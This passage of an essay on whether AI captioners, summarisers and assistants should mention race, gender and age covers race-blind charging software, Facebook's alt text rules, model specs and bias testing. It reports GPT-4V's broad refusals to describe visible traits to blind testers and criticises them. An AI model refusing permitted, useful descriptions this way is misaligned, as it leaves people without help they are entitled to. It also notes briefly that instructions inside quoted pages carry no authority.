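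The case for including a patient's race is that some inherited conditions are more common in some populations, as sickle cell disease is among people with ancestors from parts of Africa. A doctor with only a minute to read about a new patient may benefit from any clue that helps rank the possible diagnoses.

The argument against mentioning race is that it is a crude clue to ancestry. Sickle cell disease also occurs in families from Greece and India, and a doctor who thinks of it as a Black disease may be slow to test a Greek patient. The first line of a summary also influences how the doctor interprets the rest. If "Black" suggests one diagnosis from the start, the doctor may give less weight to symptoms that point to another.

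A patient's race may be only weak evidence that they have a condition. Suppose a condition affects four in 1,000 people in one racial group and one in 1,000 in all the others. People in the first group are four times as likely to have it, but 996 out of 1,000 of them don't. Having a parent with the condition would be a much stronger clue. Once the record contains a conclusive test result, race adds no information about whether the patient has the condition. So the relevance of race depends on what else the summary can include, and a summariser with access to the full record can often replace it with a more informative fact, such as "carries the sickle cell gene". But if the record doesn't contain that fact, the summariser mustn't infer it from race.

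The record can still include a patient's race when the opening line leaves it out. Hospitals need this information to check, for example, whether Black patients wait longer for pain relief.

An opening line can affect AI software as well as the doctor, which is a further reason for caution. In Subbiah and colleagues' experiment, the extra sentence, which worked much like an opening line, changed what the models selected from the rest of the text. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, found that 15 of the 16 studies that looked for gender bias in such models detected it. These studies covered many tasks and didn't test opening lines. Still, a developer could reduce the risk by having the model summarise the record with race hidden, then restoring race where the doctor has a use for it.

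### Hiding race from prosecutors

California already requires something similar of its prosecutors, under a 2022 law on race-blind charging. Before the first review of a case, their offices must hide "direct means of identifying the race" of a suspect, victim or witness (text reproduced by CounselStack). *Attorney General Bonta Issues Race-Blind Charging Guidelines for Prosecutors* (California Attorney General's Office, 2024) summarises the two steps in the state guidelines. A prosecutor first reads the masked reports and records whether to file any charges. The same prosecutor then reads the complete file, including any photographs and video, and makes the final decision. The office must keep a record of both decisions.

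*Implementation of Race-Blind Charging* (Katz, 2025), a memo to Los Angeles prosecutors, lists homicides, hate crimes, domestic violence and sex crimes among the crimes exempt from race-blind charging. The exemption for hate crimes makes sense because a prosecutor can't judge whether an attack was racist without knowing the races of the people involved.

Half of California's 58 counties use a program called bc2, and prosecutors reviewed at least 119,030 cases with it in 2025. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, by the program's developers, explains that bc2 converts a police report into text, finds the passages that describe the incident, and has a language model replace names, racial terms, some physical descriptions and locations with labels in brackets. "Victim 1 (a black woman)" becomes "[Victim 1] (a [Race 1] woman)". The program then compares the result with the original and rejects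 it if too much has changed outside the brackets, so in effect it drops information without adding any.

Unlike ordinary omission, the brackets show the prosecutor that a detail is missing and what kind of detail it is. They can also preserve useful relationships between details. People tend to be worse at recognising strangers of another race, so a prosecutor may want to know whether a witness and a suspect are of the same race. "[Race 1]" and "[Race 2]" can show that they aren't, without revealing either person's race.

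The developers tested bc2 on 1,067 police reports from across the United States:

| Information | Reports containing it before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 97.8% | 2.1% |
| Explicit race or ethnicity | 25.5% | 0.2% |
| Physical descriptions such as skin colour | 23.1% | 1.1% |
| Locations | 97.8% | 3.8% |

This is a strict test, because one missed name in a long report counts as a failure. Of the reports, 3.3% still contained something that California requires offices to hide. An earlier version of bc2 missed something in 30% of reports, counting locations. It overlooked police abbreviations such as "B/M" for a Black man, and Spanish phrases that hinted at someone's ethnicity. The developers found and corrected these errors using the same reports as in the final test, so bc2 may do somewhat worse on new reports.

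Only about a quarter of the original reports explicitly stated anyone's race. Names, streets and neighbourhoods can also reveal it, so the developers measured how well race could still be guessed. Their score is the chance that a statistical model correctly tells which of two reports is about a white suspect and which is about a suspect who isn't white, when both come from the same county. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect guessing 1.

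| Information available to the model | Score |
|---|---|
| The full report | 0.821 |
| What remains after the masking California requires | 0.702 |
| What remains after bc2's masking | 0.627 |
| Only basics such as the alleged offence and the county's population | 0.529 |

A prosecutor always knows the basics, so 0.529 is roughly the lowest score that masking could achieve. California's rule closes about 41% of the gap between 0.821 and that minimum, and bc2 closes about two-thirds. Most of bc2's advantage presumably comes from hiding locations, which the state doesn't require, though it also hides hairstyles and eye colour. These scores depend on the masking never missing anything and on another AI model's judgement of what each detail suggests about race. An experienced local prosecutor might guess better or worse.

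Masking also fails for more ordinary reasons. In Contra Costa County, prosecutors referred 17,933 cases for masked review in 2025. They abandoned masked review in 678 because the software had missed something about race, and in 1,295 because they already knew about the case or had seen identifying information. Prosecutors in Monterey County found 418 times that the masked text was too hard to read.

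A prosecutor shouldn't use a suspect's race to decide whether to bring charges, even if it helps predict the verdict. Suppose local juries convict Black defendants more readily than white ones on the same evidence. Race would then help a prosecutor who wants to win cases predict verdicts, so if relevance were the only test, a summary for that prosecutor should state it. But charging more Black suspects because they are easier to convict would extend the juries' prejudice to the decision to prosecute, and the US Constitution forbids it. As with the landlord who asks whether an applicant is Black, stating race would help the reader discriminate when they have no right to.

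A newspaper editor omits race because readers don't need it, and it does no great harm if a few of them guess. But a prosecutor who guesses defeats the purpose of masking, so the software must also hide names and streets that would be harmless in a news story. Unlike newspaper readers, the prosecutor gets the missing information at the second step, so the masking can't permanently conceal a fact that the case depends on.

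It is still uncertain whether masking makes charging fairer. Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues (2021), in *Blind Justice*, tested an earlier masking program in a large American district attorney's office and found that it didn't substantially change how often prosecutors filed charges. The office had shown little sign of racial bias beforehand, so masking had little to correct. Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2024) registered a later randomised trial, also titled *Blind Justice*, to measure whether masking reduces bias or has unintended effects on charging, and how much extra time it takes. The trial had finished by September 2026, but *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* doesn't give its results.

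The same paper raises the possibility that prosecutors who can't see a suspect's race will imagine one. In a county where most suspects are Black, they may picture every suspect as Black and treat all of them more harshly, which would be unfair even though suspects of every race were treated the same.

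## Written rules for AI systems

California's legislature decided what masking software must hide from prosecutors, but companies have mostly made their own rules for captions, alt text and assistants' answers. Some have blocked certain words or allowed them only when the model was very confident. Others have replaced "man" and "woman" with "person". OpenAI at one point trained a model to refuse.

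### Blocklists and confidence thresholds

Facebook launched its automatic alt text in 2016 with a blocklist and a confidence threshold. The company doesn't publish its policy, so Hanley and colleagues pieced it together from a research paper, company posts and press coverage. Facebook started with the 200 concepts that people most often picked out in photographs and removed 103 of them, including every gender word, adjectives such as "happy", and "landmark", which is hard for an algorithm to learn. The remaining 97 included "baby", "child", "beard" and "jewelry". The software mentioned one of these only if the model's confidence was at least about 80%, or up to 98% for a few sensitive concepts. A company representative said that race would require much higher confidence than usual.

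A blocklist is easy to check, because a forbidden word either appears or doesn't, but it is the same for every reader. For the waiting-room photograph, Facebook's system might have written "Image may contain: five people, beard, child" on every page. That wouldn't help a blind visitor looking for a colleague in his twenties, or a reader of the page about the clinic's first Black director. Most readers would also infer from "beard" that one of the five is a man, although Facebook had blocked the word "man".

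A confidence threshold implies a view of how much worse a wrong tag is than a missing one. Suppose a correct tag brings the reader a benefit *B*, a wrong one does harm *C*, and the model's confidence *p* matches how often it is right. Stating the tag is worthwhile if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, and the two are equal when *C*/*B* = *p*/(1 − *p*). A threshold of 80% therefore implies that one wrong tag is as bad as losing four correct ones, and a threshold of 98% implies that it is as bad as losing 49.

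Raising the confidence threshold removes many correct tags. Suppose a model is 85% confident about the race of each of 400 people and 99% confident about each of another 100. With a threshold of 80%, all 500 get a racial tag, and about 61 of the tags are wrong. With a threshold of 98%, only 100 people get a tag and about one is wrong, but the system withholds about 340 correct tags along with about 60 wrong ones.

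Facebook's project lead defended this kind of silence, saying that in some cases "no data is better than bad data". A ratio of 49 may be about right for a racial tag that nobody asked for. But a correct answer is worth more to a blind person who asks directly, and an assistant can explain its doubts, so the same threshold can't suit both unrequested tags and answers to direct questions. In January 2021 Facebook expanded its list to 1,200 concepts but did not say whether its policies on gender and race had changed.

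### Replacing gendered words

In 2020 Google changed its Cloud Vision service, which developers use to label images, to return "person" instead of "man" or "woman" because, in Google's view, nobody can infer a person's gender from their appearance. Amazon's service still predicted "male" or "female" from faces in April 2021, and Microsoft's captions seemed to mention gender only in some cases, according to Hanley and colleagues. Microsoft's image-captioning service has since offered developers an option that replaces "man" and "woman" with "person", and "boy" and "girl" with "child".

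Google's reason concerns what a picture can show. It would apply at least as strongly to race, but it doesn't justify removing "woman" when the page beside the picture calls the person a woman. The rule therefore suits a labelling service that receives only the picture better than it would suit an assistant that has the whole article.

Microsoft's option for gendered words lets a stock-photo catalogue keep them while a news site drops them. But the developer makes that choice for every picture and reader, so a blind user who wants to know which of two people is her brother can't turn gendered words back on.

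### GPT-4V and the blind testers

Be My Eyes, which makes tools for blind people and connects them with sighted volunteers, began testing an AI describer called Be My AI in March 2023. The app ran on GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images. Nearly 200 blind and low-vision people took part at first, and 16,000 testers were requesting 25,000 descriptions a day by September, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023).

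OpenAI trained GPT-4V to refuse questions about who a person was or about sensitive traits such as age and race. It also trained the model to refuse questions that a picture usually can't answer, such as what job a woman has or which of two people is more dangerous. The company had measured how accurately the model recognised race, gender and age across groups, but reasoned that even equal accuracy could lead to unequal harm, depending on how people used the answers. It called its refusals about people "fairly broad but imperfect" and hoped to relax them in low-risk contexts.

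The refusals treated visible traits much like invisible ones, even though a photograph usually shows whether a woman is nearer 20 or 70 and rarely shows what job she has. Testers repeatedly told OpenAI that they wanted to know the visible characteristics of people they met, people in social media posts, and themselves. Sighted people learn these things by looking around or in a mirror.

Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (18 September 2023) warned users that OpenAI's system might blur faces or leave them undescribed because of privacy concerns. The company stressed that it was not asking for people's names, which raised harder legal questions. Its users wanted "basic facial and human descriptions" to check their own appearance and enjoy family photographs.

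Privacy is a weak reason to refuse to describe someone's own face to them. It is a better reason when a phone camera could catalogue every stranger on a street, though a blind user learns little from one description without a name that a sighted passer-by doesn't already know.

A week later, OpenAI announced that it was designing an exception for Be My Eyes that would let the app describe people's faces and features without identifying anyone by name. The company left open whether models should infer gender or race from pictures at all, and whether blind people should get special consideration. An exception for one app would not help blind people when they use others.

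OpenAI's models later became more willing to answer, though not consistently. In September 2025 the company made "safe completion" its preferred way of declining, which OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe as more helpful and transparent than the earlier style of refusal. By then researchers could also get age estimates from GPT-4o, but it still often withheld all or part of its answer when Panda and colleagues mentioned a possible disability.

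### What OpenAI's Model Spec covers

The privacy section of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) forbids answering requests for private or sensitive information about people. Whether information is private or sensitive depends partly on context. The section's examples include phone numbers, home addresses and credit cards, but it doesn't address describing a stranger's appearance. A model could treat skin tone in a published photograph as not private because anyone can see it, or treat race as sensitive wherever it appears.

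The section on fairness is closer to the subject. It says the assistant should consider relevant context, ignore irrelevant details and apply the same standards in similar situations, which resembles a combination of relevance and equal mention. However, the section is mainly about decisions. In its main example, a proof of Pythagoras's theorem must get the same mark whether the student is called Mike or Maria. In another example, the assistant reports average test scores by ethnicity, so OpenAI doesn't consider every mention of race unfair.

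Under OpenAI's guidance, the assistant may summarise or translate sensitive text that the user has supplied, since the user already has it, but must not fill in missing sensitive content. By the same reasoning, a model could keep "Hispanic" from the housing association's note about the broken lift but couldn't change it to "Mexican". The guidance doesn't settle whether the repair team needs the word.

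OpenAI has since revised the document several times, most extensively on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The update removes much of the detailed style guidance and adds a section on how the model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. It also adds a default that the model should follow relevant social norms.

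The new guidance on context could help a blind user who has told an assistant once that they use a screen reader and want to hear what people look like. The default of following "relevant" social norms is less useful here, because the norms of newsrooms and accessibility advocates conflict and the model still has to decide whose are relevant.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Anthropic took a similar view in its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, which generally favours judgement over detailed rules but keeps a few absolute prohibitions. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) considers OpenAI's new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main complaint is that many of the new examples have obvious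 answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) found little independent guidance for companies writing such documents. Their own paper, *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, lists eight open problems.

### The EU's ban on inferring race from biometric data

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that categorise individual people from their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Gender and age are not on the list. Breaking the ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

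It isn't clear whether the ban covers alt text. The Act defines a biometric categorisation system as one whose purpose is to assign people to categories on the basis of their biometric data. A shop camera that records each customer's race from their face fits that definition. A captioning model's purpose is to describe pictures, but it places a woman in a racial category when it uses an image of her face to describe her as "a Black woman".

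The definition excludes a feature that is both ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons. A racial label might count as ancillary to a captioning service, but a company would find it hard to argue that the label is technically necessary, since captions work without it. The ban also exempts labelling of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, which should help developers who label test photographs by race to check for bias.

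The source of a word may therefore matter legally. If a model copies "Black" from the article about Dr Cole, it infers nothing from her face. "Dark-skinned" describes a visible feature without stating a race, though a regulator might treat it as a substitute for one. The riskiest case is answering "Is she Black?" from a stranger's face alone. Better accuracy wouldn't remove that risk, because the ban also covers correct inferences.

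### Five questions in order

A rule for describing people could combine the useful parts of these policies. For each person and each attribute, the model would ask five questions:

1. Did the user ask for this attribute, or for something that depends on it? If so, its purpose is settled, and only evidence, equal treatment and wording remain.
2. Does the source state the attribute, or does the picture show it? If neither, leave it out, and tell a user who asked that the evidence doesn't settle it.
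3. Does the purpose of the description need it? If not, leave it out.
4. Does the same reason apply to anyone else in this description, or in others like it? If so, state the attribute for them too, or find another detail that works for everyone.
5. Which wording claims no more than the evidence supports? Use the person's own term if it is known, then the source's term, then an appearance term. If none of these conveys what the reader needs, use a category term with "appears".

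The order prevents some errors. If a model checked for equal mention before purpose, it might respond to the word "Black" in its draft of the insurance summary by adding everyone else's race, when it should delete the word. If it checked wording first, it might soften a label that the description didn't need.

A user's request doesn't justify every answer, as with the landlord who wants to turn away Black applicants. OpenAI gives a similar case, in which a user asks for a flatmate advertisement that excludes white people and the assistant should write it without the exclusion. A model following the five questions could likewise describe the rental application without mentioning the applicant's race.

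Most people who ask about race give no such reason, and OpenAI tells its assistant never to question users about their intent just to decide whether to refuse. This matters for blind users, since sighted people don't have to explain why they looked at someone.

A model shouldn't state a person's ethnicity just because its confidence score is high. But when a user has asked, the model can use a lower threshold than Facebook's 98%, as long as it words the answer as an impression and the law allows it to answer.

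Describing everyone in the same way can conflict with stating only what the evidence supports. Suppose a model is writing alt text for an image of four doctors on a page about a hospital's efforts to recruit more diverse staff, and the page states the race of three. Equal mention seems to require the fourth doctor's race, but the model would have to guess it. A guess would make the alt text look consistent but could misdescribe the doctor. The model could instead describe the skin tone of all four, or attribute the three stated races to the page and add that it doesn't give the fourth doctor's race.

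### Defaults, and who may change them

A model often can't tell what a description is for, so it needs a default for each setting:

| Setting | Default for race, gender and age | What the developer may change | What the user may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| News caption | Leave out unless the story depends on them | House style, such as giving everyone's age | Nothing, as all readers get the same caption |
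| Alt text | State what the page is about. If the picture is there to show how someone looks, add skin tone, approximate age, and gender where clear | The length, and whether there is a longer version | Whether to hear the longer version |
| Assistant's answer | Answer the question. For "describe this", describe everyone's appearance briefly | What the app covers | How much to hear about anyone, now or in future |
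| Summary | Keep what the reader's task needs, and add nothing | The reader and the task | Which details from the source to restore |
| Stock catalogue | Fill in every field for everyone, with "not visible" as an option | Which fields there are | Which fields to search |

The longer alt text should describe the appearance of everyone prominent in the picture, much as Cooper Hewitt's long descriptions do.

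Some rules should stay fixed for everyone. A developer shouldn't be able to make the model present a guess as a fact or state race only for people who aren't white. Neither a developer nor a user should be able to get the model's help with unlawful discrimination.

OpenAI's chain of command could accommodate these differences. It has five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Developers and users can't override root rules, but even an implicit cue, such as something a user mentioned earlier, can override a guideline. The defaults in the table belong at the guideline level, and the prohibition on discrimination belongs at the root level. Text inside an image or a quoted page has no authority, so the model doesn't have to follow an instruction on a web page to describe visitors by race.

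If two root rules conflict, OpenAI's default is inaction. That is sensible when the action is deleting files or giving dangerous advice, but inaction in a description means leaving out a detail that a blind reader may need. This is a reason to keep the fixed rules about describing people few and narrow.

Users may also ask for something the developer has forbidden. Suppose a museum tells its app never to mention race, and a blind visitor asks whether the woman in a portrait is Black. The developer's instruction takes priority, but under OpenAI's rules the model must not mislead the visitor when following it. In OpenAI's example, an assistant restricted to metric units tells the user that it can't answer in miles. The museum's app could likewise say that it doesn't describe race, so the visitor would know to ask someone else. Answering "I can't tell from the picture" would be false if the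 wall label calls the woman a Black abolitionist.

### The waiting room again

For most of the photograph's five uses, answering the questions leads to the descriptions that seemed right at the start. The news caption about waiting times mentions nobody's race, gender or age, because the story doesn't need them. The insurance summary omits them too. If the claimant's age affected the payment, the summary should take it from the date of birth on the claim form, not from a photograph.

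The blind visitor's request depends on age and gender, and the picture shows both clearly enough. "The younger one" is a good choice because it only compares the two men, so the model could misjudge both ages by several years and still be right. The visitor didn't ask about race and doesn't need to know it.

On the page about Dr Cole, both the evidence and the purpose support the word "Black". The other people in the room don't need racial labels, because the page isn't marking a milestone of theirs. The description includes "woman" because the picture shows readers what the new director looks like. By the same default, a description of her predecessor's portrait should mention his light skin, even though his race wasn't news.

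The catalogue entry has to change, because it stated race only for the two adults who aren't white. Someone searching for "senior white man" wouldn't find the picture. A corrected entry would read "Black businesswoman, senior white man, young Asian man, and white woman with small child in a clinic waiting room". The agency could ask the people it photographed which terms they use. The child's race and gender would stay "not visible".

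In a sixth, harder use, a blind patient points a phone at the room and asks only for a description. The default is to describe everyone's appearance briefly, so the model would give a skin tone and an approximate age for each of the four adults. But skin tone may not convey that the young man looks East Asian. The model could write that he "appears East Asian", but to treat everyone equally it would then have to write "appears Black" for the woman at the desk and "appears white" for the other two. That answer would be longer, would make race more prominent than it is to someone glancing around the room, and might be illegal in Europe. Describing skin tone and waiting for a further question seems better, though a patient who doesn't know what was left out may not ask.

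### Why not just "mention only if relevant"?

Newsrooms have a much shorter rule. In the waiting room example, it would probably have produced the same news caption, insurance summary, director's page and answer to the visitor. Everyone already understands it, and it fits on one line of a prompt. The five questions may add little for a captioning tool used only by a newspaper.

The shorter rule works less well when the reader is unknown or there are many pictures. A model told to mention race "only if relevant" must decide whose purpose counts, and universities and blind applicants may disagree about that. The rule also doesn't help the model recognize when a guess lacks evidence. And as the ten team photographs showed, applying the rule case by case can lead a model to mention such details for some people but not others, which a default for the whole set would prevent.

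Forethought's *What should go in a model spec?* proposes that a good rule should help people predict a model's behaviour, make sense without specialist knowledge or the rest of the document, and leave few cases where it is unclear whether the rule applies. Facebook's blocklist does well on all these tests, yet it produced "Ten people, car" for a photograph of Kennedy's motorcade. The five questions need no specialist knowledge either, but reasonable people will still disagree about the answer to "Does the purpose need it?" Defaults prevent some of these disagreements, but not all of them.

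### Why not leave it to the model's judgement?

A capable model might write better descriptions without written rules. It could recognise situations that no rule anticipates, such as a photograph of an actor made up as an old man when the programme lists his age as 30. The reader may want to know both his apparent and actual age. OpenAI's latest revision relies more on such judgement.

In March 2026 OpenAI gave several reasons for writing rules down, and they apply well to describing people. Intelligence can replace detailed rules where there is an objective measure of success, as in mathematics, but it can't settle which of two values should take priority. A model also rarely has full information about the user's situation or what will happen to its answer, and a captioning model may not even receive the page the image appears on. Published rules also let users tell whether a behaviour is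 a mistake or intended. If an assistant refuses to mention skin tone, a blind user who can read the policy knows whether to report a fault or argue against the policy.

A model also learns its judgement partly from caption writers who label groups unequally and from raters who may be avoiding discomfort. The five questions can't correct the resulting pattern because the model processes only one picture at a time. The developer therefore has to set the default in advance.

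The rule still requires some judgement, mostly about what a description is for. OpenAI supports its own rules with a few examples, usually pairing an acceptable answer with an unacceptable one near the point where the right answer changes. Mowshowitz's criticism suggests choosing difficult examples. The university's recruitment photograph would be a good one. The acceptable answer would be short alt text reading "Four postgraduates laughing together on campus", with a longer version that gives the skin tone and apparent gender of all four. The unacceptable answer would be "A diverse group of students", which mentions that the students differ without specifying how.

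## Testing whether a model follows the rule

A developer can't tell from a handful of good captions whether a model follows a written rule, because they may not reveal omissions or unequal mention. Each of the five questions in the ordered rule needs its own test:

| Part of the rule | Test | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Did the user ask? | Ask about an attribute that the picture shows clearly | The model doesn't answer |
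| Is there evidence? | Hide the attribute, for example by using a figure seen from behind | The model states it anyway |
| Does the purpose need it? | Put the same picture on several pages | The model states it where readers don't need it, or omits it where they do |
| Does the same reason apply to others? | Change only the person's race, gender or age | The model states it for one version and not the other |
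| Does the wording fit the evidence? | Give the person's own term on some pages only | The model ignores the term, or claims more than the picture shows |

For requests, evidence and wording, the developer can simply count failures. Purpose and equal mention need more careful measures.

### Five measures

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Mention rate for a group | Descriptions of its members that state the attribute ÷ all descriptions of its members that could have |
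| Gap between two groups | Mention rate for group 1 − mention rate for group 2 |
| Flip rate | (*x* + *y*) ÷ *n* |
| Needless mention rate | Descriptions that state the attribute when readers don't need it ÷ all descriptions where readers don't need it |
| Harmful omission rate | Descriptions that omit the attribute when readers need it ÷ all descriptions where readers need it |

The flip rate comes from a swap test with *n* pairs of inputs that differ only in the person's group. The model states the attribute only for group 1 in *x* pairs and only for group 2 in *y* pairs. The gap in the same test is (*x* − *y*) ÷ *n*.

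The gap can be zero even when the flip rate is high. Suppose a model captions 100 pairs of pictures and states race only for the Black person in 15 pairs and only for the white person in another 15. The gap is zero, but the model treated the two people differently in 30% of pairs.

Some of those flips may have nothing to do with race, because a model chooses its words partly at random. If it states race in 60% of its captions for one picture, two captions of that picture will differ in whether they state race 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). The developer should therefore caption each unchanged picture twice and compare that flip rate with the one from the swap test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test of this kind, comparing two samples from the same model, so that any difference between them is due to chance.

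### Building the test set

A useful test set varies the person described, the page the description is for and the wording of the request. A developer might take 50 scenes, make four versions of the person in each, place every version on three pages and word the request in four ways, which gives 2,400 descriptions. Readers should need the attribute on one page and not on another, and the third page should be a case where reasonable people disagree, such as the university's recruitment photograph. To test a summariser, the developer changes a word in the source text instead of editing a picture.

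Whether a test finds bias can depend on the contexts it uses. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) gave 11 models transcripts of emergency calls covering 15 scenarios, varying the suspect's race, gender or religious dress. In six scenarios, all of them violent events in progress, every model gave the call the same high priority whoever the suspect was, so all the bias came from the other nine. A captioning test that used only pages about civil rights could mislead in the same way, since a model that mentions everyone's race there might still mention only some people's race on a page about payroll software.

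Sometimes the swap changes whether the model should mention the trait. If the page celebrates Dr Cole as the clinic's first Black director, a version with a white director has no milestone to report, so a flip is correct. The developer can use such pages to measure omissions and leave them out of the flip rate. The eczema guide suits both measures, because readers need to know the skin tone in every version.

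### What an edited picture changes by accident

A swap test shows the effect of race only if nothing else differs between the two pictures, and image editors often change more than they should. In *LANCE* (2023), which used a model to edit photographs, an edit that turned a woman into a lifeguard also changed her apparent gender and made her muscular. Turning "people" into "athletes" changed their apparent race. A developer who wants to show the same woman in ten jobs could end up with pictures of several different people.

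Editing a smaller area of the photograph helps. *Balancing the Picture* (2023) edited only the person and put the result back into the original, because editing the whole picture gave worse images with invented content. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) changed only the face and kept the clothes, pose and background the same across all ten combinations of race and gender.

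Editing only the face can leave a woman's face on a man's body. A model that then writes "person" may be responding to the mismatch rather than following a rule about gender. The study therefore compared pictures in which the new face matched the gender of the original body with pictures in which it didn't. A developer can also ask people who don't know the purpose of the test to list every difference they see between two versions, and drop the pairs in which they notice a change of age, expression or build. Unedited photographs are less well matched but contain no editing errors, so a gap that appears in both edited and unedited pictures is more convincing.

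### How sure the Apple figures are

The audit of Apple's summaries found that they kept "white" 53% of the time, "Black" 64% and "Asian" 89%. Whether these gaps could be due to chance depends mainly on the number of stories. AI Forensics' project page mentions 200 stories, which could mean 50 for each of the four ethnicities. The standard error, which is roughly how far a measured gap typically falls from the true one, would then be:

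√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two mention rates, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of independent stories. For white and Black people, the standard error is √(0.53 × 0.47/50 + 0.64 × 0.36/50), or 9.8 percentage points. The gap of 11 points is 1.1 standard errors, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The gap of 36 points between white and Asian people is 4.3 standard errors, which would almost never arise by chance.

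However, The Decoder reports that every story had four versions, so each ethnicity had the same 200 stories. With 200 in the formula, the gap between white and Black people is 2.2 standard errors, just past the usual cut-off of about two.

Using 2,000, the number of summaries for each ethnicity, as the sample size would be a mistake. It would give 7.1 standard errors, but ten summaries of one story aren't ten independent pieces of evidence. If the model always treated a given story the same way, nine of the ten summaries would add no information.

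The formula also ignores the fact that the auditors reused the stories. Some stories probably make any ethnic label seem worth keeping, and comparing the two versions of the same story removes that variation. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose there was one summary per version, so that "Black" survived in 128 of 200 stories and "white" in 106. McNemar's test looks only at the stories in which the two versions differ, and divides *x* − *y* by √(*x* + *y*). The same two totals can come from very different results:

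| Stories that kept only "Black" | Stories that kept only "white" | Flip rate | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 38 | 49% | 2.2 |
| 40 | 18 | 29% | 2.9 |
| 26 | 4 | 15% | 4.0 |

With ten summaries per version, the auditor can calculate for each story how much more often the summaries kept "Black" than "white", then average this gap over all 200 stories. The standard error is the standard deviation of the 200 gaps divided by √200. If the standard deviation were 30 points, the standard error would be 2.1 points and the average gap would be 5.2 standard errors. So the gap is probably real, but the auditor needs the results for each story to know how strong the evidence is.

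Repeating each request and averaging the results also makes comparisons between models more precise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that, on a coding test with 164 questions, averaging each model's repeated answers reduces the standard error of a paired comparison from about four points to one or two. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) also recommends sampling several answers, and advises against turning down a model's randomness just to get steadier numbers.

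Rephrasing a question doesn't create an independent case either. The test set of 2,400 descriptions still has only 50 scenes. One remedy is to draw 50 scenes at random from the set, allowing repeats, keep all the descriptions of each, and recalculate the gap. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results gives a range for the true gap. Many developers seem to skip such steps. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a finding by Messing (2026) that the standard errors reported for typical tests of language models are 40 to 60% too small. If the true standard error is twice the reported one, a gap reported as 2.2 standard errors is really 1.1.

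A small test can also make an unequal model look equal. To claim there is no gap, a developer should decide before the test how large a gap is negligible, say five percentage points either way, and then show that the whole 95% confidence interval for the gap lies within that limit. With mention rates near 10% and separate photographs of each group, this takes about 280 photographs per group even if the measured gap is zero.

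### Why equal rates are not enough

A model that never mentions race has no gap and never flips. Suppose a developer tests four models on 100 descriptions of Black people and 100 of white people, and readers need the person's race in 20 of each:

| Model | Mention rate, Black and white people | Gap | Needless mention | Harmful omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never states race | 0% and 0% | 0 points | 0% | 100% |
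| Always states race | 100% and 100% | 0 points | 100% | 0% |
| Treats white as the default | 28% and 10% | 18 points | 5% | 25% |
| Mostly follows the rule | 23% and 23% | 0 points | 5% | 5% |

The developer can tell that the first two models are useless only from the last two columns. The developer should also calculate both error rates separately for each group. A model could mention race in 23 of the 100 descriptions of each group and still be far less reliable for white people. For example, it might state their race in 15 descriptions where readers don't need it and in only eight of the 20 where they do.

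A model that never mentions race, gender or age would score well on most fairness tests. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 of these tests and found that 32 treated any difference between groups as unfair. They wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which require the model to distinguish between groups. One describes a shop with a no-hats rule and asks whether a baseball cap or a hijab is the item it might refuse to let a job applicant wear. The right answer is the cap, because American law generally requires employers to accommodate the hijab.

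They used two scores, difference awareness and contextual awareness. Difference awareness is the share of correct answers on questions where the groups differ, so it resembles one minus the harmful omission rate. Contextual awareness is the number of those correct answers divided by the sum of that number and the number of times the model drew a distinction where it shouldn't have. For a captioning model, the equivalent of contextual awareness is the share of its mentions that readers needed.

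Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on older fairness tests but seldom above 0.75 on these. Telling models to be unbiased lowered difference awareness in nearly every case, and some then got facts wrong that they had got right before, such as whether women are overrepresented in an occupation. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences also made them draw more distinctions where there were none to draw. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

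The models tested were from 2024 and answered questions about law, work and harm, so their scores don't predict how today's models write captions. But given this result, developers who add a line to the prompt to stop needless mentions should measure harmful omissions before and after adding it.

A model may also omit an attribute because it couldn't identify it, rather than because it misapplied the rule. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) left out the benchmark's factual questions because a wrong answer might show only a gap in the model's knowledge. When a caption omits an attribute, a developer can ask the model about that attribute directly. A correct answer shows that the model could have stated it, but if the model can't answer, changing the rule won't help.

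### Who decides what readers need

Both error rates depend on people's judgement of what readers need. Raters should see the page as well as the picture, and should decide what the reader needs before they see the model's description, because its wording may sway them. Asking raters what the reader would fail to learn or be unable to do without the detail also makes it harder for them to call a detail irrelevant when they are only uncomfortable with the word.

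Raters can agree often without agreeing about much. Suppose two people label 100 cases. Both answer "needed" for 10 and "not needed" for 80, and they disagree about the other 10, with each answering "needed" for five of those. They agree 90% of the time, but since both usually answer "not needed", they would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

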